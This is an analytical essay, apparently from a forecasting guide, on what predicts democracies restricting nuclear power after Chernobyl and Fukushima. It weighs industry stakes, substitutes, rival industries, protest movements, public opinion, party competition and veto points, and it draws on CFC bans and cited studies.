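Germany is the clearest evidence that a large industry can fail to prevent restrictions. Its nuclear industry lobbied and ran public campaigns in the late 1980s and the 1990s to restore trust after Chernobyl, but the country still passed a phase-out law in 2002. In March 2011 Germany had 17 reactors, and their owners had just won life extensions, yet it adopted a faster exit that year.

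Dei and colleagues argue that the German industry had already lost its momentum. The 2002 law limited reactors' lives, banned new plants and, from 2005, stopped the reprocessing of spent fuel. The argument is plausible, but anyone can say after a phase-out that momentum must have been low, so a forecaster needs to rely on facts available beforehand. An industry that may not build at home has only its existing plants to defend, and it has less to lose every year. By that measure, the German industry was already weaker than the French one in 2010, despite its size.

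The industry's stake is easier to see in the terms of the phase-outs. Belgium, Taiwan and Switzerland all chose to let reactors run for 40 or 50 years, so the owners could recover most of their investment. Even Germany, which brought closures forward, gave its newest reactors another decade. The last ones closed in 2023, after a short extension during the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

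The size of the domestic industry's stake seems to predict the speed and form of a restriction better than it predicts whether a government adopts one. If a democracy exports the technology or needs it for its armed forces, a forecaster can reasonably lower the chance of an announced phase-out within a year from 15% or 20% to perhaps 10%. The chance of a law that brings closures forward should fall proportionally more, from about 5% to 1% or 2%, because such a law destroys the most capital. These adjustments are judgements, since there are too few cases to calculate them. A small industry alone is not a reason to raise either figure by much, because its government may also have little reason to act.

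## Check for substitutes and for rival industries that gain

A country loses less from restricting a technology if it has a substitute, so its government is more willing to consider a ban. Rival industries, the organised industries that gain from a restriction, affect the decision differently, by giving the campaign for a ban money and political allies. The two are easy to confuse because the company that sells the substitute is often the one that gains.

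A country can have a substitute for a technology but no rival industry that gains from restricting it, or the reverse. Using less electricity can replace part of a reactor's output, but few companies profit from it. British coal miners had strong reasons to oppose nuclear power in the 1980s, even though their government was trying to depend less on coal.

### Fossil fuel interests after Chernobyl

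Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, asked whether coal, oil and gas interests used Chernobyl to turn politicians against nuclear power. They start with the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant, 15 of which were democracies in 1985. Before the accident, the average democracy added about one reactor a year. Afterwards it added about 0.7 fewer a year, while the other 19 countries showed no change. When the model allows for national income or for each country's trend, growth fell in both groups, by 1.0 to 1.2 reactors a year in democracies and 0.3 elsewhere. Democracies had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, so a larger drop was also possible there.

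To find out why, the study examines two democracies more closely. In the United States, it matches donations from fossil fuel companies to votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were absent more often and cast fewer anti-nuclear votes. After Chernobyl, members who received more cast more anti-nuclear votes and fewer pro-nuclear ones. The shift was strongest on close votes.

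Donations from fossil fuel companies also rose by about 40% relative to those from other companies in the 1986 election cycle, and stayed high through the 1990s. After Fukushima, they were about 145% above their level before Chernobyl. The first increase is statistically weak and came mainly from more companies donating rather than larger donations. The 1986 cycle also began more than a year before Chernobyl.

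The newspaper evidence covers the three best-selling dailies in each state, from six months before Chernobyl to six months after. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, but newspapers that already relied more on their advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. The estimate implies that a newspaper with twice the share of such advertising published about 17% more of these articles, slightly less than the 20% given in the paper.

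Britain provides a cleaner test, because miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, each of these MPs made about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, a large increase on a very low average. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' MPs also did not start talking more about health or hospitals, so general worry about public safety probably doesn't explain the change. The increase began in 1987, shortly before a general election, rather than in the first months after the accident.

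The British miners show how little a rival industry can achieve without allies in government. Their MPs were in opposition, and the Conservative government wanted nuclear power partly so that it would depend less on the miners, whose eleven-month strike it had just defeated. Britain opened another nuclear plant in 1995. Mining jobs fell from 114,000 at the end of 1985 to 49,000 in 1990.

The American results are harder to interpret. Only seven of the 37 bills that Makarin and colleagues class as "high-stakes" concern building, licensing or closing plants. Most of the others deal with international agreements or research budgets. Their example of an anti-nuclear bill would have set up permanent stores for nuclear waste, which the industry might well have welcomed. Before Chernobyl, donations were associated with more pro-nuclear votes on the high-stakes bills, and Makarin and colleagues suggest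 that companies gave money to the opponents they most wanted to win over. If companies chose whom to fund based on votes before the accident, they could have done so afterwards too.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the cross-country results count operating reactors, which appear years after the decision to build them. The United States had no construction starts between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, and Power Magazine reports that 100 American units had been delayed or cancelled by 1983. American companies had therefore stopped launching new projects well before Chernobyl, and the number of operating reactors probably levelled off because those companies had finished the last of their old projects.

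Other explanations for the American decline include rising costs, construction times of more than a decade and weaker demand for electricity, according to Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S*. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics. This suggests that local opposition raised costs, with or without help from the fossil fuel industry. Local opposition can be hard to distinguish from a rival industry's influence because the rival can pay others to campaign. Makarin and colleagues cite a $200,000 gift in 1970 from the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield to Friends of the Earth, but most environmental groups do not disclose their donors.

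*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports in its abstract that the slowdown in democracies was larger where fossil fuel reserves were large. This result would be more useful to a forecaster, who can look up a country's reserves before an accident happens. But it is missing from the July 2024 version, which is also preliminary. In March 2026, Makarin's *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* still listed the paper as unpublished, with a "major revision coming".

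The study gives fairly good evidence that rival industries campaign harder after an accident, but much weaker evidence that they cause restrictions, because neither country banned nuclear power after Chernobyl.

Makarin and colleagues also estimate the years of life lost to the slowdown. They calculate from satellite data that an additional nuclear plant saves about 816,000 years of life by replacing dirtier sources of power. They multiply this by the 389 reactors they estimate the world would have gained since 1986 without Chernobyl, which gives 318 million lost years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

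They warn against taking the total literally, since their pollution data start only in 2001 and they could not estimate the benefit of fewer meltdowns. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), thinks the index that converts pollution into years of life is somewhat high, but accepts the overall conclusion. Another reason to think the total is too high is that the 389 are individual reactors, while the saving is for a whole plant, which often has several. Still, even a much smaller figure would far exceed Chernobyl's known death toll, so any estimate of the harm from restricting a technology should include the harm done by its substitute.

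### Britain, Germany and Japan after Fukushima

If substitutes decided the outcome, the countries that most needed nuclear power should have kept it. Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka (2013), in *Climate policies after Fukushima*, compared three countries and found almost the opposite:

| | Japan | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy needs met from domestic sources, including nuclear, 2009 | under 20% | 40% | 80% |
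| Nuclear share of electricity, 2009 | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Policy by late 2012 | Plan to close all reactors in the 2030s | Phase-out by the end of 2022 | New reactors |

Japan planned to give up nuclear power even though it had little other domestic energy. Of Japan, Germany and Britain, only Britain was firmly committed to building more nuclear plants, though it had oil and gas of its own. Even if we leave Japan out, the country that abandoned nuclear power, Germany, had depended on it more than Britain did.

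Britain's position was weaker than it appears from the 2009 figures. It had been a net importer of gas since 2004, and the government expected a shortage of generating capacity around 2015 as old nuclear and coal stations closed. Gas was the obvious replacement, but Britain had a legal duty to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050. A forecaster should therefore check whether a substitute is compatible with a country's other commitments. But Germany had a similar climate target, so the targets cannot explain why the two countries chose differently.

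People's expectations of the substitutes may have mattered more. In 1991, 60% of Germans thought nuclear power would be a major source of energy in 30 years' time, but by 2004 only 26% did. The share who wanted it to be one fell much less, from 26% to 19%. Many Germans had apparently put up with nuclear power because they thought there was no alternative, and then came to believe there was one. The ethics commission that the government appointed after Fukushima also argued that there were alternatives when it recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade.

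Germany's substitutes for nuclear power worked well in the first year. Closing eight reactors cut the country's nuclear output in 2011 by about 32 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours). New renewable generation replaced 60% of this, and lower net exports covered the rest. Germany still exported more electricity than it imported, and generation from fossil fuels fell slightly, according to Skea and colleagues.

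Makarin and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that reached a much less favourable conclusion. It found that the closures led Germany to burn more fossil fuel, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Both results could be right if they are based on different comparisons. Fossil generation can fall from one year to the next and still be higher than it would have been if the new wind and solar power had replaced coal instead of reactors.

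Japan had to find substitutes much faster. It bought more gas and coal abroad, which was costly for a country that already imported more than 80% of its energy. It also used less electricity. Consumption in the Tokyo area in July and August 2011 was 16% below the year before, partly because factories dimmed their lights and carmakers moved shifts to the weekend. In November 2012 only two reactors were running, yet there was no severe shortage. But a country that accepts weekend shifts and expensive fuel for a year or two may not want them for decades, and Japan later restarted some of its reactors.

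### Germany's renewable energy industry

In *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, Hoffman and Durlak (2016) argue that Germany also had a rival industry in 2011. Renewable sources supplied 10% of its electricity in 2005, 20% in 2011 and 25% in 2012. Germany had large producers of clean energy technology, such as Enercon, Nordex and Siemens. Hoffman and Durlak describe the industry as eager to fill the gap that nuclear power would leave, and as far more developed than those in the United States and France.

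The growth figures show that a substitute was available and improving quickly, but not that the industry campaigned for the phase-out or influenced it. The paper contains no record of lobbying, donations or meetings with ministers. Siemens is also not a clear example of a rival to nuclear power, because it was in the nuclear business itself until 2011. The published version, Hoffman and Durlak (2018), *The Shelf Life of a Disaster*, compares only Germany and the United States, and its abstract does not mention the renewables industry.

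Germany's renewable energy industry already existed in October 2010, but it did not have enough influence to stop parliament from voting to extend the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. The government reversed course a few months later, after the Fukushima accident and with state elections approaching. It seems likely that renewable energy made the reversal affordable, but that most of the pressure for it came from elsewhere.

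In Japan, by contrast, the government's quotas before the accident would have brought renewable sources to only 1.35% of electricity consumption by 2012, and the power companies complained that adapting the grid would be expensive. Japan therefore had no comparable industry ready to expand when its reactors stopped.

### CFCs in spray cans

The restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1970s are a good check from another field. CFCs were used as propellants in most spray cans and as coolants in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Every government received the same warning, but they reacted differently. Because it was a scientific warning and not a disaster, the case can't show how governments react to a sudden shock.

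Sweden announced the first ban on CFCs in sprays in January 1978, and Norway, Denmark and Canada followed, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). Canada may have been slower than this suggests, because EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978), a press release from the American environmental regulator, describes a voluntary reduction there, with rules still to come. The United States ordered a ban in March 1978 that stopped companies from making CFCs for most sprays in October and from making the sprays themselves in December. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, waited until 1980 and then only limited production and use.

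Europe had substitutes for CFCs. *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a study of a possible ban for the European Commission, found that propane and butane could replace CFCs in most sprays. These gases are highly flammable and dissolve other ingredients less well, so companies would have to redesign some products. Three years' notice seemed a little short for this, but five seemed enough. A ban would probably eliminate no more than 3,000 of the spray industry's roughly 43,000 jobs.

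The companies that made CFCs had more to lose. Sprays accounted for about 70% of the EEC's sales of the two main CFCs, and a ban would have left the average CFC plant running at less than 40% of capacity, too little to be viable. Ten companies made CFCs in France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, but Denmark, the EEC member that acted early, had no producer.

That pattern fits an explanation based on the industry's stake, but the American case does not. The United States had five CFC producers and accounted for about half of consumption in the OECD countries in 1974. It differed by 1978 in that most of its spray makers had already switched to other gases. CFC emissions from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the ban began. In Europe, CFCs still propelled 80% to 100% of personal sprays such as deodorants.

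SC Johnson, an American maker of household products, was one of the first companies to switch, and stopped using CFCs in June 1975. By its own account in *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, using propane and isobutane instead saved it millions of dollars. It announced the change in full-page newspaper advertisements and labelled its cans as CFC-free, which gave its competitors a commercial reason to switch too. However, the change also led SC Johnson to stop selling antiperspirants in Britain, where it had been the market leader.

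The best evidence that substitutes matter is how the American ban treated different uses of CFCs. The government banned them in deodorants and hairsprays but exempted certain medical inhalers, aircraft maintenance products and other uses it considered essential. It put off a decision on refrigerators and air conditioners. The known alternatives for cooling, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were toxic, flammable or inefficient, and existing equipment was hard to convert. The chemical, the warning and the government were the same for all these uses, and the restriction applied mainly where a replacement was easy. The ban cut the use of CFCs in American sprays by about 95%, according to the Federal Register (1993).

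### Questions to ask about any technology

A forecaster can answer four questions before an accident:

- **What replaces it?** Answer separately for each main use, because a government can ban the easy uses and exempt the rest, as the United States did with CFCs. Using less of the service also counts.
- **At what cost?** Include imports, pollution and any conflict with climate targets or other commitments, as well as the price.
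- **How soon?** Compare the time a replacement needs with the deadline in the forecast question. If it needs five years, an immediate ban is unlikely, but a phase-out with a distant date is still possible.
- **Who sells it?** Look for domestic companies or unions with allies in the governing party, and for evidence that they have campaigned before. Check whether the technology's own makers or users also sell the replacement, because they may then accept a restriction.

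If a domestic replacement is already growing quickly, it seems reasonable to raise the chance that a democracy announces a phase-out within a year from 15% or 20% to perhaps 25%. If the only replacement is expensive imported fuel, or will take more than a decade to build, 10% seems closer. These figures are judgements. A government with alternatives may not want to use them, as Britain shows. A rival industry with no affordable substitute to sell justifies adding a few percentage points at most, and only if the government listens to it.

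## Assess opposition movements, green parties and public opinion

Many people who campaign against a technology do not sell an alternative to it. Some belong to protest groups or green parties, and others are simply worried. Their influence after an accident depends heavily on how well organised they were before it.

A policy window may stay open for only a few weeks, which is too short to found an organisation, agree on demands and win over a party. Groups that did this years earlier can organise protests within days. They can also explain why a distant accident matters at home, and they may have a policy ready for a government to adopt.

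When Chernobyl exploded in 1986, West Germany already had an organised campaign against the Wackersdorf reprocessing plant, which the Social Democratic Party (SPD) had opposed since 1984. After the accident, the SPD government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a new type of reactor at Kalkar, and that autumn the party's federal congress called for a phase-out within ten years, according to Koopmans and Duyvendak. The French and Dutch anti-nuclear movements were already weak. The French movement had shrunk after the Socialists took office in 1981 and kept building reactors. The Dutch movement had largely dissolved after failing to close the country's two plants that same year.

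Governments can also calm protest with a quick concession. The Dutch government postponed its decision on new plants after Chernobyl, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. The Swiss government postponed its most disputed project, at Kaiseraugst, in October 1986, which kept protest there from growing further. A delay like this might count as a moratorium in a forecast question, but it is much easier for a government than a phase-out.

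The arguments that opponents had ready also mattered after Fukushima. Hoffman and Durlak found that American and French policymakers treated the accident as a technical problem that better safety preparation could solve. German protest groups instead stressed the similarities between Germany and Japan, which made an accident at home easier to imagine. The study relied mainly on official reports and news coverage, which show how people described the accident but not whether those descriptions changed anyone's mind.

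The clearest advantage was an existing policy. The German parliament could act within four months of the accident because it was tightening a plan agreed eleven years earlier, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Historic achievement German govt praises nuclear exit decision ten years*.

### Twelve democracies after Fukushima

Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, compared 12 established democracies between March 2011 and March 2013. They wanted to know when an accident leads to large-scale debate and protest, and when these in turn change policy. For each country they used reports from national news agencies, newspaper editorials, opinion surveys, and databases of laws and parliamentary business. They arrived at two hypotheses:

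- An accident is more likely to change policy when intense protest agrees with the views of the general public and has the backing of major political allies.
- An accident is more likely to produce intense protest when opponents can build on an existing debate and use organisations and resources they already have.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these two hypotheses as a guide for future research. They developed both from the 12 cases, so the same cases cannot confirm them.

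Chernobyl is a rough test because it falls outside the period studied. It fits the hypothesis about protest, since protest grew most where opponents were already in a dispute, over Wackersdorf in West Germany and over Kaiseraugst in Switzerland, where construction was about to begin.

The evidence is weaker for the hypothesis that policy change becomes more likely when protest, public opinion and political allies align. After Chernobyl, West Germany had mass protests, an anti-nuclear majority and a major party, the SPD, calling for a phase-out, but the federal government continued to support nuclear power. The lack of an ally in government does not by itself explain this, because the SPD and the Greens were also in opposition in 2011, when the government gave way. One failure does not refute a hypothesis about likelihood, but protest, opinion and allies were apparently not enough in 1986.

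### How the German movement reached government

The German movement grew out of a local dispute over a nuclear plant planned at Wyhl, in the southwest. Farmers, students, clergy and the local hunting association opposed it together. Builders started work on 17 February 1975, and residents occupied the site the next day. Pictures of the police eviction drew national attention, a court suspended construction in March, and the developers gave up the project. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is affiliated with the Green party, tells this story from the movement's side in *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*.

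Later protests were larger and more violent, as Kitschelt's theory would predict for a political system closed to new demands. At Brokdorf, in the north, about 30,000 people gathered in 1976, and construction stopped the following autumn. When it was due to restart in 1981, 100,000 protesters faced more than 10,000 police, according to *The fall of German nuclear power* (Mecklin, 2013). The plant eventually went ahead.

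Activists founded the West German Green party in 1980, and in 1998 it entered the federal government as the SPD's junior partner. In 2000 the government reached an agreement with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. Parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act in 2002, according to BASE, the federal office responsible for nuclear waste, although the Heinrich Böll Foundation dates the phase-out law to 2000. The government published the law on 26 April 2002, the sixteenth anniversary of Chernobyl. The Federal Ministry for the Environment's *New Atomic Energy Act enters into force* (2002) describes the phase-out as "the logical response to Chernobyl".

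The German anti-nuclear movement took 27 years to get from the Wyhl protests to a national phase-out law, which came 16 years after Chernobyl, the accident that did most to increase the movement's support. A forecaster who saw the crowds of 1986 would have been right to expect a phase-out eventually but wrong to expect one within a year.

National culture does not explain the strength of anti-nuclear movements very well. In the 1970s France had the most active movement in Europe, and French protesters joined the occupation of the reactor site at Wyhl in West Germany. By the end of the 1980s the French movement had almost disappeared, and German activists dominated the few protests at French plants near the border. A forecaster should therefore look at what a movement has done in the past few years rather than at its reputation.

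Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that moderate success keeps a movement active. Between 1975 and 1989, about 26,000 people per million inhabitants took part in anti-nuclear protests in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, where opponents had stopped some projects and were still fighting others. The figure was only 9,000 in France, where opponents had stopped very little, and 15,000 in the Netherlands, where they had blocked new plants but found little political support for closing the old ones. Four countries are too few to establish this pattern, but it is easy to check elsewhere. If it holds, the movement most likely to react strongly to an accident is one that has recently stopped some projects and is still fighting others.

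### Taiwan and Japan between the accidents

Chernobyl also strengthened the antinuclear movements in Taiwan and Japan, but neither changed national policy in the following years. In *The Legacy of Antinuclear Movements in the Inter-Disaster Period*, Ando argues that what each movement built between 1986 and 2011 helps explain why only Taiwan's succeeded after Fukushima.

In Taiwan, the new Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) opposed nuclear power in its first charter, in 1986. Allying with the DPP gave activists a wider audience but made the issue partisan, and opposition to nuclear power within the ruling Kuomintang faded. The DPP was also unreliable. In 1996 its leaders in parliament quietly traded away a bill against new plants for other concessions.

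The DPP failed to stop Taiwan's fourth nuclear plant after 2000, but two laws passed while it was in office were useful to the anti-nuclear movement. A 2002 law made a "nuclear-free homeland" an official goal, though without a date, and a 2003 law allowed citizens to propose national referendums. Activists also learned not to depend on the party. They organised hundreds of screenings of a documentary about villagers near the fourth plant, worked with a large rock festival on the beach behind the site, and started their own annual concert in 2009. By 2011 they could reach young people with no loyalty to the DPP. In January 2017, with the DPP back in power, parliament passed a law to close every reactor by 2025.

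In Japan, Chernobyl brought many city dwellers into the anti-nuclear movement, especially mothers worried about contaminated food. Activists collected more than 2 million signatures for a law to end nuclear power, but they had no strategy for winning over members of parliament, and parliament never discussed the petition. New anti-nuclear parties did badly in the 1989 upper house election. The movement's later victories were mainly local, such as a 1996 referendum in the town of Maki that stopped a planned nuclear plant.

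The main ally of Japan's anti-nuclear movement, the Japan Socialist Party, shrank to a few seats. The Democratic Party of Japan, which replaced it as the main opposition, depended partly on the votes of electricity workers. The Democratic Party called nuclear power a transitional source of energy in 1996, but redefined it as a critical one before the 2007 upper house election. It was in government when the Fukushima accident happened. Kim (2017) describes Japan's activists as the weakest of the groups involved in nuclear policy and says they failed to bring about electoral change. Anti-nuclear feeling did not affect the outcome of the December 2012 election, according to *Nuclear Policy and Regulation in Japan after Fukushima* (2015).

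Ando is probably too hard on the Democratic Party of Japan. Although its government lacked close ties to the anti-nuclear movement, in 2012 it planned to close all reactors in the 2030s, and voters then replaced it. The years after Chernobyl allow a fairer comparison of Japan and Taiwan, because the accident happened in neither country. Both countries' movements failed in those years, even though Taiwan's had the support of a much stronger party than Japan's did. However, Taiwan was only beginning to democratise, so its opposition party had little power to help.

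### What opinion polls can predict

Polls are the easiest evidence of opposition to find. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 52% of Germans wanted their country to rely less on nuclear power, by far the highest share among the large European countries, according to RANE's *Nuclear Power in Europe After Fukushima* (2011). Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power* dates this sceptical majority to the early 1980s. Germany was also the country that later reversed its policy, but public opposition had not stopped its government from extending the lives of its reactors in 2010.

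A change in opinion after an accident might be more informative. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries, excluding Japan. In March and April 2011, interviewers asked people whether they favoured nuclear power at the time and whether they had before the accident. Support fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell in nearly every country, by between 1 percentage point in Colombia and 19 in Iraq, and did not change in Spain.

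Latré and colleagues then tested whether national circumstances explained these differences. Support fell more in countries closer to Fukushima, but this result disappeared when they excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Support also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but only because of China and Russia. Whether a country had reactors, relied on them heavily or had a free press made no significant difference.

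People in the survey had to recall their earlier opinion just after hearing questions about the accident. Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the fall. They also counted only people who switched sides, so they missed those who moved from mild to strong opposition, and these people might be the most likely to protest.

Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, used polls from before and after the accident, so their results don't depend on respondents' memories. Among people with an opinion, support for nuclear power fell by about 9 percentage points on average. Distance from Fukushima had no reliable effect in their comparison of 28 countries. They conclude that, apart from a country's dependence on nuclear power, national circumstances explained little. In their results, though, having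 any reactors at all seems to be what limited the fall, since the share of electricity they supplied made no clear difference.

Bauer and colleagues found that the countries whose publics reacted most strongly to Chernobyl also reacted most strongly to Fukushima, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation covers only 11 countries, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.96, and Italy, where support for nuclear power fell very sharply both times, may account for much of it. Reactions to Three Mile Island hardly predicted reactions to Chernobyl. Bauer and colleagues attribute the link between the Chernobyl and Fukushima reactions to cultural memory, but it could also arise because the same movements and parties responded to both accidents.

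The last comparable accident is a reasonable guide to how a public will react to the next one, but a worse guide to what the government will do. After Fukushima, support for nuclear power fell almost everywhere, but only a handful of governments restricted it.

Opinion can also follow policy instead of leading it. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the size of the anti-nuclear majority in eight countries with the share of each country's 1974 nuclear plans that it had carried out by 1988:

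| Country | Anti-nuclear majority, 1978 (points) | Anti-nuclear majority, 1987 (points) | Share of nuclear plans carried out by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| Britain | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |

A negative figure means that more people supported nuclear power than opposed it. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

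Early public opinion does not seem to have determined nuclear policy. Countries with larger anti-nuclear majorities in 1978 tended to build slightly more nuclear power, though the correlation was weak (0.28). By 1987, opposition tended to be strongest where the least had been built (−0.81). Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that people came to see nuclear power as a problem where opponents had stopped it, and accepted it where stopping it seemed hopeless.

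Their inference fits France and Belgium well, but Italy less well. The 1987 figures come after Chernobyl, which could have turned Italians against nuclear power and then led their government to close its plants. The table has only two measurements, nine years apart, so it cannot show whether opinion or policy changed first, though it does suggest that an old poll is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Do mainstream parties decide?

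In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a book on Western Europe, Müller, Thurner and Schulze conclude that nuclear policy became part of the competition between mainstream parties, which proved "remarkably flexible" about their positions when government office was at stake. They draw on seven detailed country studies, shorter accounts of the remaining countries and a statistical analysis. They object to the familiar account in which established parties and business interests defend growth against protesters, Greens and critical citizens. MZES's *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, a description of the research project behind the book, calls public opinion an important driver of policy but adds that politicians made critical decisions with a good deal of autonomy.

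Germany's reversal in 2011 supports this view. *Europe After Fukushima* (Uekoetter, 2012) calls it a "dramatic conversion". Germany already had an anti-nuclear movement, a Green party and a sceptical majority a few months earlier, when vigorous protests failed to stop the extension of reactor lives. The new factors were the accident and the electoral danger it created, with a state election due in Baden-Württemberg about two weeks later.

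Parties' behaviour in and out of office supports it too. While in opposition, the French Socialists encouraged the anti-nuclear movement, but they disappointed it in office, as Taiwan's DPP later did. A forecaster should therefore discount what an opposition party promises after an accident. The German coalition of 1998 did keep its promise, perhaps because the SPD needed the Greens for its majority and the Greens could hardly give up the cause their party had grown out of.

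But competition for office does not determine whether parties turn against a technology. British parties compete just as hard, and neither of the two largest turned against nuclear power after Fukushima. Britain's anti-nuclear movement had long been weak, so opposing nuclear power would probably have gained them few votes. In Germany the movement had spent decades turning voters against nuclear power, so a mainstream party that supported it could lose votes. It seems likely that the popularity of restriction depends on organised opposition, and that party competition then determines when a government adopts it.

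The relative weight of the two still differs between countries, and a forecaster can look for signs of it before an accident:

| What to look up | If organised opposition matters more | If party competition matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Past changes of policy | They followed growing protest or the entry of a green party into government | They came close to elections, with little change in protest |
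| Promises made in opposition | Parties kept them because an ally or movement could punish them | Parties dropped them after taking office |
| Agreement between the main parties | Strong protest still won concessions | Nothing changed until one main party broke ranks |

Germany shows both patterns, since its 2002 law depended on the Greens being in government but its 2011 reversal happened without them in government. South Korea looks more like a case of party politics, because its phase-out policy came with a new president rather than a national protest movement. In such countries, the positions of the likely next leaders are more informative than the size of demonstrations.

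It seems reasonable to raise the chance of an announced phase-out within a year from 15% or 20% to perhaps 30% for a democracy with a national movement, a public majority against the technology and a major party that already wants to restrict it. A higher figure would be hard to defend, because West Germany had all three in 1986 and kept its policy. The chance seems closer to 5% where there is no national movement and every major party supports the technology, as in France in 1986. If the movement has already won a phase-out law, the forecaster should not raise the estimate once for the law and again for the movement.

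## Find the veto points and who can act without them

Opponents of a technology can win over the public and a major party and still fail if an upper house, a court or a coalition partner blocks the restriction. Any of these can also help opponents by stopping a government from lifting a ban. A forecaster needs to know who can block a decision and what happens if they do.

### Veto points and veto players

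The idea of a veto point comes from research on health policy. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why some European governments managed to impose reforms that doctors opposed. Politicians in Switzerland, France and Sweden proposed similar changes. By 1970 Sweden had put its hospital doctors on salary and France had introduced compulsory insurance and controls on fees, while Switzerland still had no national health insurance.

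Immergut argues that the outcomes depended on whether anyone could overturn the government's decision. The strength of the medical profession does not explain them. Doctors were scarcer in Sweden than in the other two countries, and over 90% of them belonged to a single association, but they lost the most. The Swedish government had a secure majority in parliament, so doctors had nowhere to appeal. In Switzerland, interest groups could force a referendum. Swiss voters rejected a tuberculosis law in 1949 that included compulsory insurance for people on low incomes, although it had passed one chamber unanimously and the other with all but three votes.

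France is the most convincing case because its constitution changed while its doctors stayed the same. Under the Fourth Republic, governments had unstable majorities, and a few members of parliament could block a bill. The 1958 constitution let the government issue some laws by decree, and within two years the government had imposed fee controls and full-time salaried hospital posts. Majorities in both chambers backed proposals for different rules, but the government ignored them.

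A chamber that the government firmly controls is not a veto point in Immergut's sense. It can become one after the next election, so a forecaster's list of veto points can go out of date.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, turned the idea into a general theory. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change current policy. It can be an institution named in the constitution, such as the American president, House or Senate, or a party in a governing coalition. In an earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), Tsebelis predicted that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

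Suppose nuclear policy runs from 0 (close every reactor now) to 100 (build as many as possible), and the present rule is at 60. A party whose ideal is 40 will accept any rule from 20 to 60, because none is further from its ideal than the present rule. Its coalition partner, whose ideal is 70, will accept only 60 to 80. The two ranges meet only at 60, so nothing changes. If an accident moves the partner's ideal to 55, the partner will accept 50 to 60. The coalition can now restrict nuclear power, but only as far as 50. Adding a third party with an ideal of 30 makes no difference, because that party would accept any rule the other two can agree on.

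The number of veto players matters less than the position of the one who most wants to keep the current rule. *Veto Points Revisited* gives an example of how counting them can mislead. In the 2000s, Slovakia's government passed radical health reforms fairly smoothly even though the opposition had many chances to block them, while Hungary's attempt failed even though its opposition had very few.

### Veto players protect whatever rule is in force

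Veto points protect whatever rule is already in place, even if industry opposes it. In Tsebelis's example, having many veto players keeps budget deficits high in a country used to high deficits and low in a country used to low ones. Veto points similarly make a ban harder to pass where a technology is legal and harder to lift where it is already banned.

Veto points protect whatever happens if nobody acts, which may differ from what is happening now. Belgium's reactors were running in March 2011, but the 2003 phase-out law was still in force, so the government could return to the phase-out by dropping its efforts to change the law.

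The theory is also better at predicting which countries won't make large changes than which will. Many veto players make such changes unlikely, but having only one just makes them possible. Britain and France both had fairly centralised governments in 2011, and both kept nuclear power. Of the four governments that announced or sped up a phase-out that year, three (Germany, Belgium and Switzerland) were coalitions in federal countries.

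These three cases do not refute the theory, because a government can announce a phase-out without passing a law. Switzerland's parliament did not pass the government's plan until September 2016, more than five years after the announcement. Opponents then forced a referendum, and about 58% of voters approved the plan in May 2017. Germany passed its law within four months, but the opposition Social Democrats and Greens supported it, so the main parties were unusually close on the issue.

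### Japan after 2011

Japan is outside the base rate, but it shows the effects of veto players before and after a disaster. Hymans (2011) argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* that their growing number had entrenched Japan's nuclear policy before the Fukushima accident, and that this also affected whether the country would give up nuclear power afterward. The Democratic Party government's 2012 plan to close all reactors in the 2030s never became law.

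But reactors in Japan have to stop for regular inspections, and after the accident they needed new approvals to restart. By September 2013 none was running. Parliament had not voted to close them, but the default had changed from operation to shutdown.

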